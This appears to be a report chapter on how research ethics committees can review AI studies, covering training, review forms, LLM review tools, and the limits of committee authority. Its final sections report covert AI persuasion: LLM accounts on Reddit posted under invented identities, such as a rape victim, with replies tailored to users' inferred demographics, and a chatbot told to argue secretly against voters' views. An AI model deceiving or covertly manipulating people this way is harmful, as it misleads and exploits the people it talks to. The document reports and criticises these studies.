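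## Can committee members and researchers be trained for it?

If a committee recruits a data scientist, its other members must still understand the advice before they vote, and a committee without one must notice when it needs help. Training could help with both, but what new members usually get leaves little room for AI. In Britain they start with three workbooks and a two-hour online induction, according to the Health Research Authority's *REC member learning resources*. In the United States, NIH (2025) has its new board members sit in on a meeting as guests. An Irish course for lay people covers AI only in an optional fifth module, together with biobanking, and learners get their certificate for completing the other four, according to Children's Health Ireland.

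### What members learn, and what it costs

*Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) describes a three-hour session for committee members. Aucouturier and Grinbaum developed it for irecs, the EU-funded project that also surveyed European reviewers about their training needs. They had little to build on, as none of the 106 courses listed in a 2017 review of ethics teaching offered specific training on AI in health care.

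Trainees receive a two-page checklist and a short glossary in advance. In the first hour, a trainer explains the technical and ethical basics. In the second, groups review mock research projects, and in the third they compare their findings. The checklist has eight parts, covering topics such as the role of AI in the project, data, bias, human oversight, and effects on society and the environment. One mock project is an AI coach meant to prevent relapses of depression. Another is a model that predicts how viruses might mutate, to help design drugs. The third is a system for diagnosing breast cancer that several hospitals train together without pooling their patients' data.

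Trainees have to pick out the most serious problems in each project. For the drug project, Aucouturier and Grinbaum put misuse first, because someone could use the simulated viruses to develop a weapon.

The glossary suggests how much a short course leaves out. It defines twelve terms, including machine learning, fine-tuning, bias, hallucination and synthetic data, but it omits training data, test data and all measures of performance, such as sensitivity. A committee member could learn all twelve terms and still accept 80% accuracy as good evidence that a test for a rare condition works.

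Members can also study alone, using irecs's free online modules on AI in health care, gene editing, biobanking and extended reality. The European University Association's announcement, *irecs project launches new research ethics training in emerging technologies*, also mentions a two-day course in Amsterdam for people who want to teach with the modules.

In the United States, PRIM&R charges for most of its courses. The prices below come from PRIM&R's *AI Programs*.

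| Course | Length | Members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory webinar | About 1 hour | Free | $190 |
| Seminar on reviewing AI research | One session | $240 | $350 |
| Hands-on course | Three 2-hour sessions and two practical labs | $325 | $450 |

PRIM&R's webinar, *Founding the IRB's AI Proficiency*, covers common terms and how to make consent material understandable. In the seminar, PRIM&R teaches people to distinguish research that uses AI from research that develops it, and gives them questions to ask about each. Sending a 15-member board would cost $3,600 at the lower price. The most expensive course, PRIM&R's *Hands-On Training on Artificial Intelligence*, would help least with reviews because it is mainly about how ethics offices can use AI in their own work.

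A board with enough expertise can do the teaching itself. In an August webinar, Emory IRB (2026) presented a question for each of four stages that data passes through in an AI study: whether identifiable information enters the system, whether the trained model could reveal something about a participant, whether keeping the model creates a realistic risk of disclosure, and whether its output could affect anyone's care. For example, the second and third questions apply to a model fine-tuned on clinical notes, and the fourth applies to a chatbot that gives advice.

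### A mock proposal, step by step

The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners have published six invented applications for ethics review, free for anyone to use. They concern online misinformation about an industrial chemical sold as a cure, artificial data on iodide in seawater, a robotic hand that responds to muscle signals, software that links tattoos to London gangs, a game that recognises the emotions of autistic players, and an app that records what social media show people. Trainees first read an application with three general questions in mind: what harm the project could do, what would reduce it, and what else they need to know and from whom. They then turn to a list of prompts for that case.

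The game is a good exercise for a committee that reviews health research. The applicants want to help autistic people recognise emotions. Software would read a player's face through a camera, and the other characters would react, approaching a friendly player and withdrawing from an angry one. Eight people with a diagnosis of autism would play in three two-hour sessions. An eye tracker would measure their attention, and afterwards they would fill in a questionnaire about whether they had become more aware of their emotions. A trainee could work through the application like this:

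1. Ask what the software predicts. The applicants would train it on faces that annotators have labelled with emotions such as anger or happiness. The labels record how a face looked to a stranger, which may not be what the person felt. One collection consists of 700 images from 37 films, so it shows mostly actors. The applicants nevertheless promise "objective measurements" of how players feel.
2. Ask whose faces are in the data. The applicants don't say whether any belong to autistic people. If autistic people express emotions differently from the people in the images, the software will misread exactly the people it is meant to help.
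3. Follow a mistake through to the participant. Suppose the software takes concentration for anger. The characters withdraw, and the player learns something false about their own feelings. The applicants admit that errors could confuse players and damage their trust in themselves, but they propose no way to prevent or detect this. The committee could ask them to compare the software's readings with players' own reports before using it in the game, and to set a rule for stopping.
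4. Ask whether the study can answer its question. With no questionnaire before the first session and no comparison group, it can't show that anyone's awareness increased. Even if six of the eight reported an improvement, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 93%. The eye tracker doesn't help, because it can't tell whether the software recognised an emotion correctly. Eight people may be enough for a pilot study of whether the game is usable, but the applicants also want to evaluate its effectiveness.
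5. Trace the data. The applicants explain where they will store the questionnaires and the eye-tracking data. They say nothing about the images of players' faces, which the software has to capture, if only for a moment. They also call the data anonymous because codes replace the names, although the lead researcher keeps the list that links the two until the project ends.
6. Ask who takes part. The application gives no ages and doesn't explain how the team will make the information sheet suitable for the participants. Nor does it mention any autistic people who helped design the study.

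A committee that found all this should return the application. Its most serious problems are that it includes no safeguard against misreadings and nothing about face images. A better consent form would not fix either problem.

The Institute's own prompts for this case cover the labels, the possible distress and the involvement of autistic people. They also usefully raise whether the people in the training images agreed to this use, and whether hospitals might later use the software to monitor patients. But they don't mention the number of participants, the missing first questionnaire or the players' face images. This is partly deliberate. The writers invented the projects to avoid singling out real researchers, accepted some loss of scientific realism, and ask readers to look past the precise methods. A trainer who wants to teach members to examine methods will have to add questions like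 those in steps 4 and 5.

### What the evaluations measured

A common model for evaluating training has four levels: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they work differently afterwards, and what results from that. *Ethical engagement with artificial intelligence in faculty research education* applies this model to workshops that taught university researchers to use AI ethically. On average, 290 participants rated the relevance of the content 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, and their confidence in using AI tools in future research 4.4. These scores show that participants were satisfied, but not how much they learned.

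The results for committee members are more limited. Aucouturier and Grinbaum held sessions in France and South Africa and report favourable comments on the checklist, but not test scores or the number of trainees. The Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence for its mock proposals is that experts at a workshop found them useful. Learners can take a quiz at the end of irecs' online module *AI in Healthcare*, but nobody else sees their answers. They can also fill in a questionnaire for the project's evaluation. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a final evaluation report on irecs as a whole.

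The nearest comparison that measured learning is a study of a general research ethics course. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* reports that 161 members of 11 committees in Nepal took a two-day course of about 12 hours and answered the same 30 questions immediately before and after it. The average score rose from 18.2 to 20.6, and the share of members who scored above 70% rose from 21% to 48%. The results for the individual questions add up to a larger rise, from 16.6 to 22.0, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

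The gain was also uneven. The share who knew that researchers need approval to amend a study rose from 27% to 81%, but the share who knew that most regulations require approval even for studies with minimal risk fell from 62% to 55%. The researchers suggest that members were revising earlier beliefs, but some may have left more confused. The study had no comparison group, and because members took the test on the last afternoon, it can't show what they remembered when they next reviewed a protocol.

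The organisers of a Nigerian programme on genetic research plan to go further, according to *Building Capacity for the Ethical Conduct of Genetic and Genomic Research*. Every year, they will survey the chairs of two local boards and the national committee about how their committees evaluate protocols, conduct meetings and keep records. The survey will at least cover changes in practice, though it still relies on chairs' opinions of their own committees.

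None of these evaluations measures whether review improves. Researchers could test this with the deliberately flawed protocols proposed earlier for measuring the gap. They would train a random half of the volunteer committees, then compare how many flaws each half found six months later.

### How much a short course can teach

In three hours, a lay member can learn to ask good questions about an AI study, but will often be unable to judge the answers. Anyone can learn to ask whether images of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data, which has a yes-or-no answer. If the member asks how the team allowed for differences between hospitals' scanners, the answer is harder to judge, because it may be a paragraph of statistics that sounds convincing whether or not it is right. A trained member can still recognise that the committee needs an expert to assess that answer,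 and this may be the most valuable thing a short course can teach a committee that rarely consults experts.

The same course won't suit everyone. Aucouturier and Grinbaum found that members' backgrounds varied so much that they would not all value the technical material equally. In Nepal, 50 of 61 doctors improved their scores, compared with 15 of 27 nurses. The groups are small, but a trainer should probably expect such differences and set aside time for people who have never studied statistics.

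Training can also make members too confident. Aucouturier and Grinbaum warn their trainees that a completed checklist may give a false impression that a project is ethically sound. A member who has just learned twelve terms might feel less need to call an expert. Evaluators who measured only members' confidence would mistake this overconfidence for success.

Some of what members learn will go out of date. Aucouturier and Grinbaum considered hallucinations less pressing in the latest language models than in those of 2021 and 2022, but noticed that many committee members ranked them as the most serious concern about such models. In July 2026, WHO still described hallucinations as a common feature of many models. A member who learned either view as a fact could misjudge a study. It is safer to learn to ask for the error rate of the model the study will use.

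Questions like this one stay useful longer than facts about particular models. Aucouturier and Grinbaum expect their materials to stay usable for at least five years, which is plausible for most of the checklist but optimistic for a glossary of AI terms. The Irish course recommends a refresher every three years, but a committee that reviews language models will need updates more often. It could spend half an hour every few months on an AI study it has already reviewed, and ask the researchers what went wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that institutions collect such cases and share them with one another, so that committees can also learn from studies they didn't review.

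### Training the researchers

Even well-trained committee members see a study only when someone submits it. In *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, Hang Yuan, Claudia Vanea, Federica Lucivero and Nina Hallowell argue that recruiting experts and training members both leave responsibility for ethical reflection entirely with committees, and that researchers should share it. Their example is the University of Oxford's four-year doctoral programme in health data science, whose students mostly come from mathematics, statistics and computer science.

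The students take lecture courses on data protection, ethical problems such as algorithmic bias, and responsible research. In the first year they also complete two group projects and two individual ones, and present an assessment of the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year they do the same for their doctoral research, in front of their supervisors and classmates. By then they have assessed five projects they know in detail, which is far more practice than a committee member gets from a three-hour session.

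The evidence that the programme works is two reflections by Yuan and Vanea, who were then second-year students. One describes learning to look for problems at every stage of a project. For example, a researcher who shares code on the website GitHub might accidentally publish a password that gives anyone access to participants' data. The other deals with uncertainty. The rules on consent for identifiable data are clear, but it is less clear whether researchers should tell participants about unexpected findings that affect their health. Researchers can still decide on a policy in advance and explain it to participants. For the hardest cases, the students recommend "being reasonable", by which they mean combining ethical instinct, agreement among informed peers, cultural norms, and attention to harm and benefit.

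These accounts are thoughtful, but they come from two students who wrote the paper with two of their teachers, one of whom is responsible for the ethics training. The paper does not compare them with students elsewhere or independently check whether anyone's research changed. The four accept that it is too early to know whether the students will become responsible researchers. They also admit that the training must be good and unbiased, so it may need new committees to review it, which could bring back the original problems. Some students may finish the course with no wish to act on it, and the teaching takes time and money.

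Even so, trained researchers can prevent harm that no committee could catch. A careless upload to GitHub happens after approval, and exempt studies may never reach a full committee. Yuan and colleagues also expect trained researchers to become better at evaluating other people's work. If so, programmes like Oxford's could eventually supply some of the specialists committees now struggle to find.

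But a researcher who sees a risk may still decide to take it. The second reflection discusses a study in which Stanford University researchers trained a model to identify people's sexual orientation from their photographs on dating websites, without their consent. The researchers warned that others could use such technology against people a society considers undesirable, and then published the method. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists research of this kind among controversial projects that passed institutional ethics review, so the committee didn't prevent it either. Training might have led the researchers to ask for consent or choose another question, but it would not have removed their interest in publishing a striking result. Training researchers therefore improves the applications that reach a committee and protects people in studies that never do, but it can't replace review by people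 with no stake in the result.

### Certificates for researchers, placements for reviewers

WHO wants training for researchers to be more than voluntary, and suggests ethics certification for people who develop AI for health. The certification would cover responsible research in general, with additional training on AI. Funders could then refuse money to researchers who haven't completed the training and shown that they understood it. WHO already offers three relevant online courses, one of which uses cervical cancer screening to show how to build ethics into the design of an AI tool.

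WHO argues that doctors have a duty to put patients first and face sanctions if they don't, whereas AI researchers have no such duty, and those at companies work in their employers' interest. This describes the problem fairly, but a certificate would solve only part of it. It could ensure that a computer scientist knows what an ethics committee does and when a project becomes research on people, which would prevent some mistakes. It would not create the duty or the sanctions unless someone could withdraw it for misconduct. A funder's requirement to hold one would not bind a company that pays for its own research. Committees would also have to avoid assuming that a certified applicant's study is safe, because passing a course is little evidence of that.

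Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, propose accreditation for reviewers instead. They write mainly about conferences and journals that check AI papers for ethical problems, and question whether reviewers from the humanities and softer social sciences always have enough technical knowledge. In their example, ethics reviewers might reject a paper on how to explain a language model's behaviour because the model is biased, even though the method is meant to expose such bias. They propose that reviewers spend a minimum period as an intern in industry or in a university department such as computer science or statistics.

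A placement would teach more than a course, because the reviewer would see how data go missing and how a model that did well in testing fails on new patients. But a full-time month is about 160 hours, which few unpaid members could spare. A committee might reasonably ask one paid administrator to do a placement, but not everyone. Requiring one for membership would drive out most lay people, who are valuable partly because they do not think like researchers.

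Greene and colleagues also hope that placements would help reviewers empathise with data scientists. Empathy would suit their aim of calmer debate between disciplines, but a research ethics committee needs some distance from the people whose work it judges, and a reviewer trained at a company might later have to review that company's protocol. A hospital could avoid most of these problems by placing the administrator with its own statisticians for a few weeks, to help check a model that the hospital has bought and has no stake in defending.

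## Can better forms or AI tools make up for missing expertise?

Recruitment and training bring more knowledge into the committee. It takes fewer resources to make researchers supply facts that members might not think to ask for, usually on an extra form. Some ethicists also want LLMs to read protocols and look for problems.

### What the forms ask

A board has to decide based on the information it is given, says Huston, an interviewee in *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit*. Some research teams explain their studies badly, and forms are meant to fix that.

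The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health system, has tried a form with eight questions about AI research. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) sets them out. Researchers who develop an AI tool must describe how their data represent the people it is meant for, how they will limit bias and how they will measure the tool's effectiveness. If the tool affects participants, they must say whether it informs human decisions, drives them under human oversight, or acts alone. Researchers who expect to profit from veterans' data must also say what veterans will get in return.

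In the pilot's main case, a company wanted to compare its blood test for lung cancer with a biopsy, and the names of both the company and the project included "AI". The protocol did not make clear whether the test involved machine learning, or whether anyone would train software on the patients' scans. The board used the questions to press for answers, and after several rounds it learned that the company had no product that used AI. The company withdrew the study and took it to a second site, where the study also closed.

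The questions helped here only to establish a plain fact, which didn't require anyone to evaluate a model. The other evidence is praise from reviewers. In Kansas City, where the board used the questions on four of seven AI studies, one reviewer said they had "helped us ask the right questions". Makridis and colleagues conclude that the questions speed up review, but they report no review times and don't compare the four studies with the other three. All nine co-authors worked for the department, whose AI institute paid for the research.

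Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) announces a pilot form that researchers must attach to any application involving AI, even if the AI only transcribes interviews. The form covers risks such as bias and hallucination, and how the team will tell participants about the AI. It also applies to exempt studies. It could help a board without a specialist recognize when a study needs one.

WHO's list of essential information, such as a language model's error rate, is shorter and harder to satisfy.

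*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes matching the amount of review to a project's stage of development and its potential effect on people. The idea comes from an earlier white paper, *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence* (Eto, Lifson and Vidal, 2025), which also calls for boards to work with teams from across the institution. *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool v2.0* (Eto, 2025) offers an interactive version, where a reviewer picks a stage and the types of risk and gets prompts for discussion.

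The most detailed document is the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center, a US research and policy centre, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs review boards. The framework uses the same three stages as the white paper: discovery, translation and deployment. The University of Washington bases its own guidance largely on these two documents. The two documents are not independent, since Eto and Lifson both sat on the task force behind the framework.

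| Tool | Who works through it | Most useful feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA questions | Researcher | Shows how far the AI controls decisions | Doesn't ask what happens to the data of people who withdraw |
| Northeastern form | Researcher | Reveals AI in exempt studies | Relies on researchers to recognise AI |
| WHO list | Researcher | Demands an error rate | Applicants may not have the information |
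| Staged review | Board and its office | Saves effort on low-risk projects | Reviews lightly when developers choose their data |
| MRCT framework | Reviewer | Asks what change would bring a study back to the board | Rarely explains what a good answer looks like |

### One tool, three studies

Suppose a US hospital wants software that detects heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The team plans three studies, and the board uses the MRCT framework for each.

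In the discovery stage, the team trains the software on 60,000 stored ECGs from patients who also had an ultrasound scan of the heart, which gives the correct diagnosis. If the hospital first removes everything that could identify the patients, the board generally has nothing to review. If it doesn't, the reviewer asks where the data came from, whether the patients' consent covers this use, and what agreements govern it. The MRCT Center suggests that boards also ask whether data are "linkable" to a person, even if the records contain no names.

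In the translation stage, the software scores the ECGs of 2,000 new patients. Their doctors don't see the scores, and a year later the team checks which patients have been diagnosed with heart failure. The reviewer asks what the software is for, how the team will measure false positives and false negatives, and what it will do about any bias. The framework's list for this stage omits the question of whether participants should receive medically important results, which appears only under deployment. Yet in this study a patient could have an alarming score for a year without anyone telling them or their doctor.

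In the deployment stage, doctors at ten clinics see the scores and use them to decide who needs a scan. A falsely low score could delay a diagnosis, so the risk is more than minimal and the full board must review the study. The board asks who checks the scores and how quickly, whether the software is locked or keeps learning, and what drop in performance would require a new review. It must also consider whether the software is a medical device under FDA rules. An administrator without technical knowledge can make a good start on that question. Software that advises doctors is exempt from those rules if it meets four criteria, but the first excludes software that analyses a signal such as an ECG. The board then considers 28 more questions under six headings, from human oversight to informed consent.

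Review is lightest at the first stage and heaviest at the last, which suits the risk to participants, but the team makes its most important technical choice at the start. Doctors order heart ultrasounds mainly for patients they already suspect of having a heart problem, so the software may be poor at finding the unsuspected cases the clinics want to find. By the time the full board meets, correcting this could mean starting again.

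### Good answers and plausible ones

A competent team will have an answer to every question on a form. All the answers below could be true.

| Question | Plausible answer | What it leaves out | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the data represent the patients? | The ages, sexes and ethnic groups match those in the clinics | A doctor already suspected heart disease in most of the training patients | A cardiologist |
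| How did you test accuracy? | On a random 20% of the ECGs, which we set aside | Some patients had several ECGs, so the same person may be in both sets | Someone who has tested models |
| Will a person oversee the software? | A doctor makes every decision | A busy doctor may never look again at a patient with a low score | A clinic doctor or nurse |
| Is the software locked? | Yes, it will not change during the study | The clinics' ECG machines may differ from the hospital's | An ECG technician |

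Only one of these gaps clearly requires a data scientist. A board could find people on the hospital's own staff who would notice the other three, but it would have to show them the answers.

Forms would help more if they asked for facts instead of descriptions. "How many patients have ECGs in both the training data and the test data?" has a right answer, zero, and any member can see whether the applicant gave it. A specialist has to write such questions, but only once, and hundreds of committees can then use them. Existing forms contain few such questions. The VA mostly asks researchers to "describe" their plans. The MRCT framework asks whether there has been "adequate" validation, which an inexperienced reviewer can't judge.

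Even a well-written form covers only the flaws its writers foresaw, and the board usually has to take the applicant's word for the answers. The designers of these tools don't offer them as a replacement for expertise. The MRCT Center tells boards to seek advice on complex, unfamiliar questions. Eto's *Empowering IRBs to Review Explainability Tools in Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research* recommends combining a good checklist with trained members and an expert in AI and data on the board.

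### The proposal for a specialised language model

An LLM can raise a question that nobody thought to put on a form. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, propose that boards develop models adapted to ethics review, in six steps:

1. Collect past protocols, the board's questions and decisions, minutes, policies and laws.
2. Choose an existing model to build on.
3. Train it further, first on ethics review in general and then on the institution's own records.
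4. Connect it to a store of documents, so that it can look up current rules and earlier cases.
5. Test it, partly by comparing its advice with past decisions of the board.
6. Audit it once it is in use, and keep training it on cases where the board disagreed with it.

The model could screen applications for missing information, suggest a level of review, and draft a preliminary report. It could also check whether a decision is consistent with the board's earlier ones and answer members' questions during a meeting. People would still make the final decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues have not built such a model and call for pilot studies.

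This plan is sensible for most research, but it has a serious flaw for AI research because steps 3, 5 and 6 treat the board's decisions as the standard, and a board without technical expertise may have decided badly. WHO's account of the teenagers' voice study, for example, includes no question about a comparison group. A model trained on records like that would learn that a diagnostic study doesn't need one. If it produced the question anyway, it would score lower in step 5, and if the board dismissed the question in step 6, further training would make the model less likely to produce it again.

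Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognise that an AI tool that draws on a board's past decisions can reproduce the board's blind spots, and they suggest audits and feedback from a wide range of people. For AI studies, it would be simpler to give a general model access to the institution's policies but not to the board's past decisions.

### How models have done in tests

In 2024, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave four general LLMs seven case studies and asked them to respond as members of an ethics committee. The models did well on consent, and the consent forms they drafted contained all the basic elements. The models did less well on the risks to participants, ways to reduce those risks, and whether a placebo was acceptable. According to *EthicAlly*, more specific follow-up questions generally corrected the omissions. However, to ask those questions, a reviewer must already suspect what is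 missing.

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on an easier task, extracting key facts from Japanese research documents. Each model did every task ten times. GPT-4o gave the study's aims and background fully correctly in 80% of attempts, and GPT-4 did so in 30%. Both were right every time about the study's design, risks and benefits. One person marked the answers, without comparing them with human reviews.

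GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on its instructions. When Fukataki and colleagues specified where to look and how to answer, it listed the same two benefits to participants every time. With ordinary instructions, it listed between three and eight, and sometimes counted the protection of personal information as a benefit. A board that weighed a study's risks against eight benefits, most of them spurious, could easily approve research it should refuse.

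*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested how well three models could check participant information sheets against British standards, using 32 questions about each of six clinical trial applications. Two reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated 78% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers "very good", compared with 57% for ChatGPT-4o and 45% for Microsoft Copilot. Claude was also the fastest, at about seven minutes. But checking a document against written standards is the part of review that needs the least expertise.

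The test of the tool EthicAlly comes closer to real review. Its developer, who heads an Austrian ethics committee, had ChatGPT-4o write 25 fictional social science proposals, each with an ethical problem built in. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward and promised that refusing would not affect their care. EthicAlly, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, found the intended problem in 24 of the 25. It missed the one in a plan to encourage homeless people to take jobs. The developer saw this plan as pressure to conform, but many human reviewers would also have considered it harmless.

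With only 25 proposals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%. *EthicAlly* reports no results for proposals without a problem, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A good result on a surgeon's influence over patients is also weak evidence that the model would detect the same patient in both the training data and the test data.

These models are now old, and published research lags behind newer ones. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) came out in October 2026 but used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Abstract Evaluation Tasks*, tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on scoring research abstracts. No published study seems to have tested whether the latest models can find the flaws in an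 AI protocol. These models are much more capable than those of 2024 and can probably supply more statistical knowledge than most committee members, so the weaknesses that Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found are poor evidence of what the latest models would miss.

### Confidentiality and the small board

Protocols often contain trade secrets and unpublished ideas. Fukataki and colleagues consider it inappropriate to analyse them with models that run on a company's servers. EthicAlly sends proposals to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Users are told that nobody keeps the data, and they must confirm that they have removed details that identify participants.

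Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that an institution can run a smaller, openly available model on its own computers. This protects the protocol, but someone has to install, adapt and test the model, and the boards that most need help are the least likely to have such a person. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, quotes Joel Seah, a co-author of the proposal, as saying that some US IRB offices are "quite literally, an office of one". Seah expects commercial boards to adopt AI tools first because they can afford to build them. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports critics' concern that commercial boards would put efficiency first.

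### Relying on the model too much

The harm from over-reliance depends on what members would have noticed without the model. Suppose that members find 30% of technical flaws and 80% of local problems, such as a clinic that participants can't easily reach, while a model finds 80% of the technical flaws but only 40% of the local problems. If the members read the protocol independently and then add the model's findings, they will catch 86% of the technical flaws and 88% of the local problems. If they accept the model's report instead of doing their own review, they will catch 80% and 40%. Compared with reviewing without the model, over-reliance would improve this committee's technical review but halve the number of local problems it finds.

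Committee members should write down their own concerns before they see the AI model's, so that they are less likely to defer to it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest training members to question the model's output, but they also suggest starting human review from the model's preliminary report, which makes that deference more likely.

Critics also worry that members will think less about ethics if they believe a machine has already done the hard part. If a model sorted more AI studies into exempt or expedited review, the full board would also get even less practice at reviewing them. Supporters hope that automatic checks will give members more time for difficult questions, but that will happen only if institutions don't use the time saved to send them more protocols.

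### Applications written to please the model

Researchers can use the same tools as the committee. EthicAlly is meant to help them fix problems before they apply. The University of Virginia's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* describes a chatbot, developed with the research protection office of a federal standards agency, that helps researchers think through ethical questions and drafts the protocol and consent form. Models can also grade proposals. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, human scorers rated ChatGPT-o1 the most accurate of the models that wrote proposals, and LLM scorers rated it joint first with DeepSeek R1.

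An applicant can therefore revise a protocol until a model flags no more problems. Sometimes this will improve the study. If the model flags that the ECG team hasn't said whether any patients are in both sets of data, the team might separate the data properly, or it might just add a sentence saying that it has. The model can't tell the difference because it is given only the protocol. For studies with serious risks, a board could ask for evidence, such as a short statement from a hospital statistician who has checked the data.

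Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB of a US health system, told Kusterbeck that researchers already count on the board to catch errors, while the board counts on researchers to ensure the science is sound. An AI model used by both sides could make each feel even safer. Harter's board now asks applicants whether they used AI to write the protocol. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI and take full responsibility for what they submit.

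### Judging an AI reviewer

A doctor who uses a diagnostic program has the medical training to question its advice. Seah told Kusterbeck that ethics committee members may lack the formal ethics training to question an LLM's advice in the same way. When the study involves AI, many members also lack the technical knowledge to do so.

Committee members without technical expertise can still check much of an AI model's output. If the output lists a missing comparison group as a concern, a member can look in the protocol and ask the researchers. But members can't tell whether the list is complete, because a short list could mean that the study is sound or that the model missed something. The committee can safely treat the listed concerns as questions for the applicant, but it should never treat the absence of concerns as a reason to approve.

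Porsdam Mann and colleagues value newer models that show their reasoning step by step, because committee members can examine it. But *EthicAlly* and the MRCT Center both cite research that casts doubt on whether the displayed steps reflect how a model reached its answer, so reading them helps less than it might seem to.

Testing is more reliable, and the committee doesn't have to design the test. Specialists could use the deliberately flawed protocols proposed earlier for measuring committees' expertise. Testing a model would be much easier than testing a committee, since a model can review the same protocol a hundred times without taking volunteers' time. Suppose a model finds five of the six flaws but raises nine objections to the corrected version. Members don't need to understand machine learning to decide whether finding those flaws is worth answering nine needless questions, especially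 if they found only two of the six themselves. The specialists would have to keep the protocols secret, or the answers might end up in later models' training data. They would also have to repeat the test whenever a company replaced its model.

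## What would a well-informed committee still be unable to do?

Recruiting a data scientist, training the other members and finding an AI model that reliably spots flaws would let a committee judge almost any AI study it receives, but would not remove the limits on its authority. It still couldn't review a study that nobody has to submit, or refuse one because of what other people may do with the results. It would also have to decide before many of the risks appear, and researchers at some universities would be free to ignore its decision.

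### Four limits on authority

First, a well-informed committee would still not see studies that use only de-identified data, because such data fall outside the Common Rule. A model trained on these data can still harm people whose data the researchers never used. If a team trains a model on images of mostly fair skin, the people at risk are the dark-skinned patients whom doctors later examine with it, and removing names from the images does not protect them. A data scientist on the board might spot this problem within minutes if the board reviewed the study.

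Research on algorithms can escape review even when the data are not anonymous. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford University's regard a study as research on people only if people are its topic. Studies of algorithms therefore don't qualify, and most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without the board's review. Researchers who study public social media posts also seem to skip review often. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis of studies that used Reddit data. Only 13.9% of them mentioned an ethics board or anything similar, though some of the others may have had approval without mentioning it.

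The second limit applies to studies that do reach a US board. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In the Stanford study of sexual orientation and dating photographs, the gravest danger was that a hostile government might copy the method, which is the kind of effect the clause excludes. A reasonable defence of the clause is that without it, members could block research because they disliked its likely conclusions, and that nobody can predict very well how others will use a finding. But AI researchers often produce a working tool as well as a finding, and a tool's uses are easier to foresee.

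The third limit is that a committee approves a plan before the study begins, and researchers may change it if the first weeks go badly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot. For some of the voters, they instructed it to argue covertly against their views on a universal basic income. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. This gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject, and the share rose to 60%. These additions were probably harmless, but nobody could have assessed them from the original plan. The boards at Yale and Columbia had in any case deemed the study exempt, so it did not need full review, regardless of how much their members knew about chatbots.

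The fourth limit is that some committees outside the US can only advise, whereas US boards can refuse the studies they review. The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences has only this advisory role, and in 2025 its advice became the subject of an international dispute.

### The experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, where people post an opinion for others to argue against. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted replies there written by language models, to measure how well AI persuades people. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), a Washington Post report, says they started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks,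 21 of these were "shadow-banned", meaning other users could no longer see their posts. The researchers continued with the remaining 13.

The researchers compared three kinds of reply. For the first, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. For the third, the researchers used a model trained further on replies that had won deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the software generated 16 replies to each post, a model ranked them, and the top-ranked one went online after a random delay. The researchers said they read every reply first to make sure it was harmless. By their own figures, the AI was three to six times as successful as human users.

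Many replies were posted under invented identities. One account claimed to be a victim of rape, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the replies and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 657 of them, or 43%. The researchers behind the accounts had approved these replies for posting, so they can't have missed the invented identities.

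In March 2025 the researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and informed users on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers first defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the rules, then apologised and decided not to publish it.

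### What the committee knew and advised

The committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to the university's account in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The university told Ho that the study involved chatbots "in online forums and subreddits", so the committee knew that AI would talk to real people.

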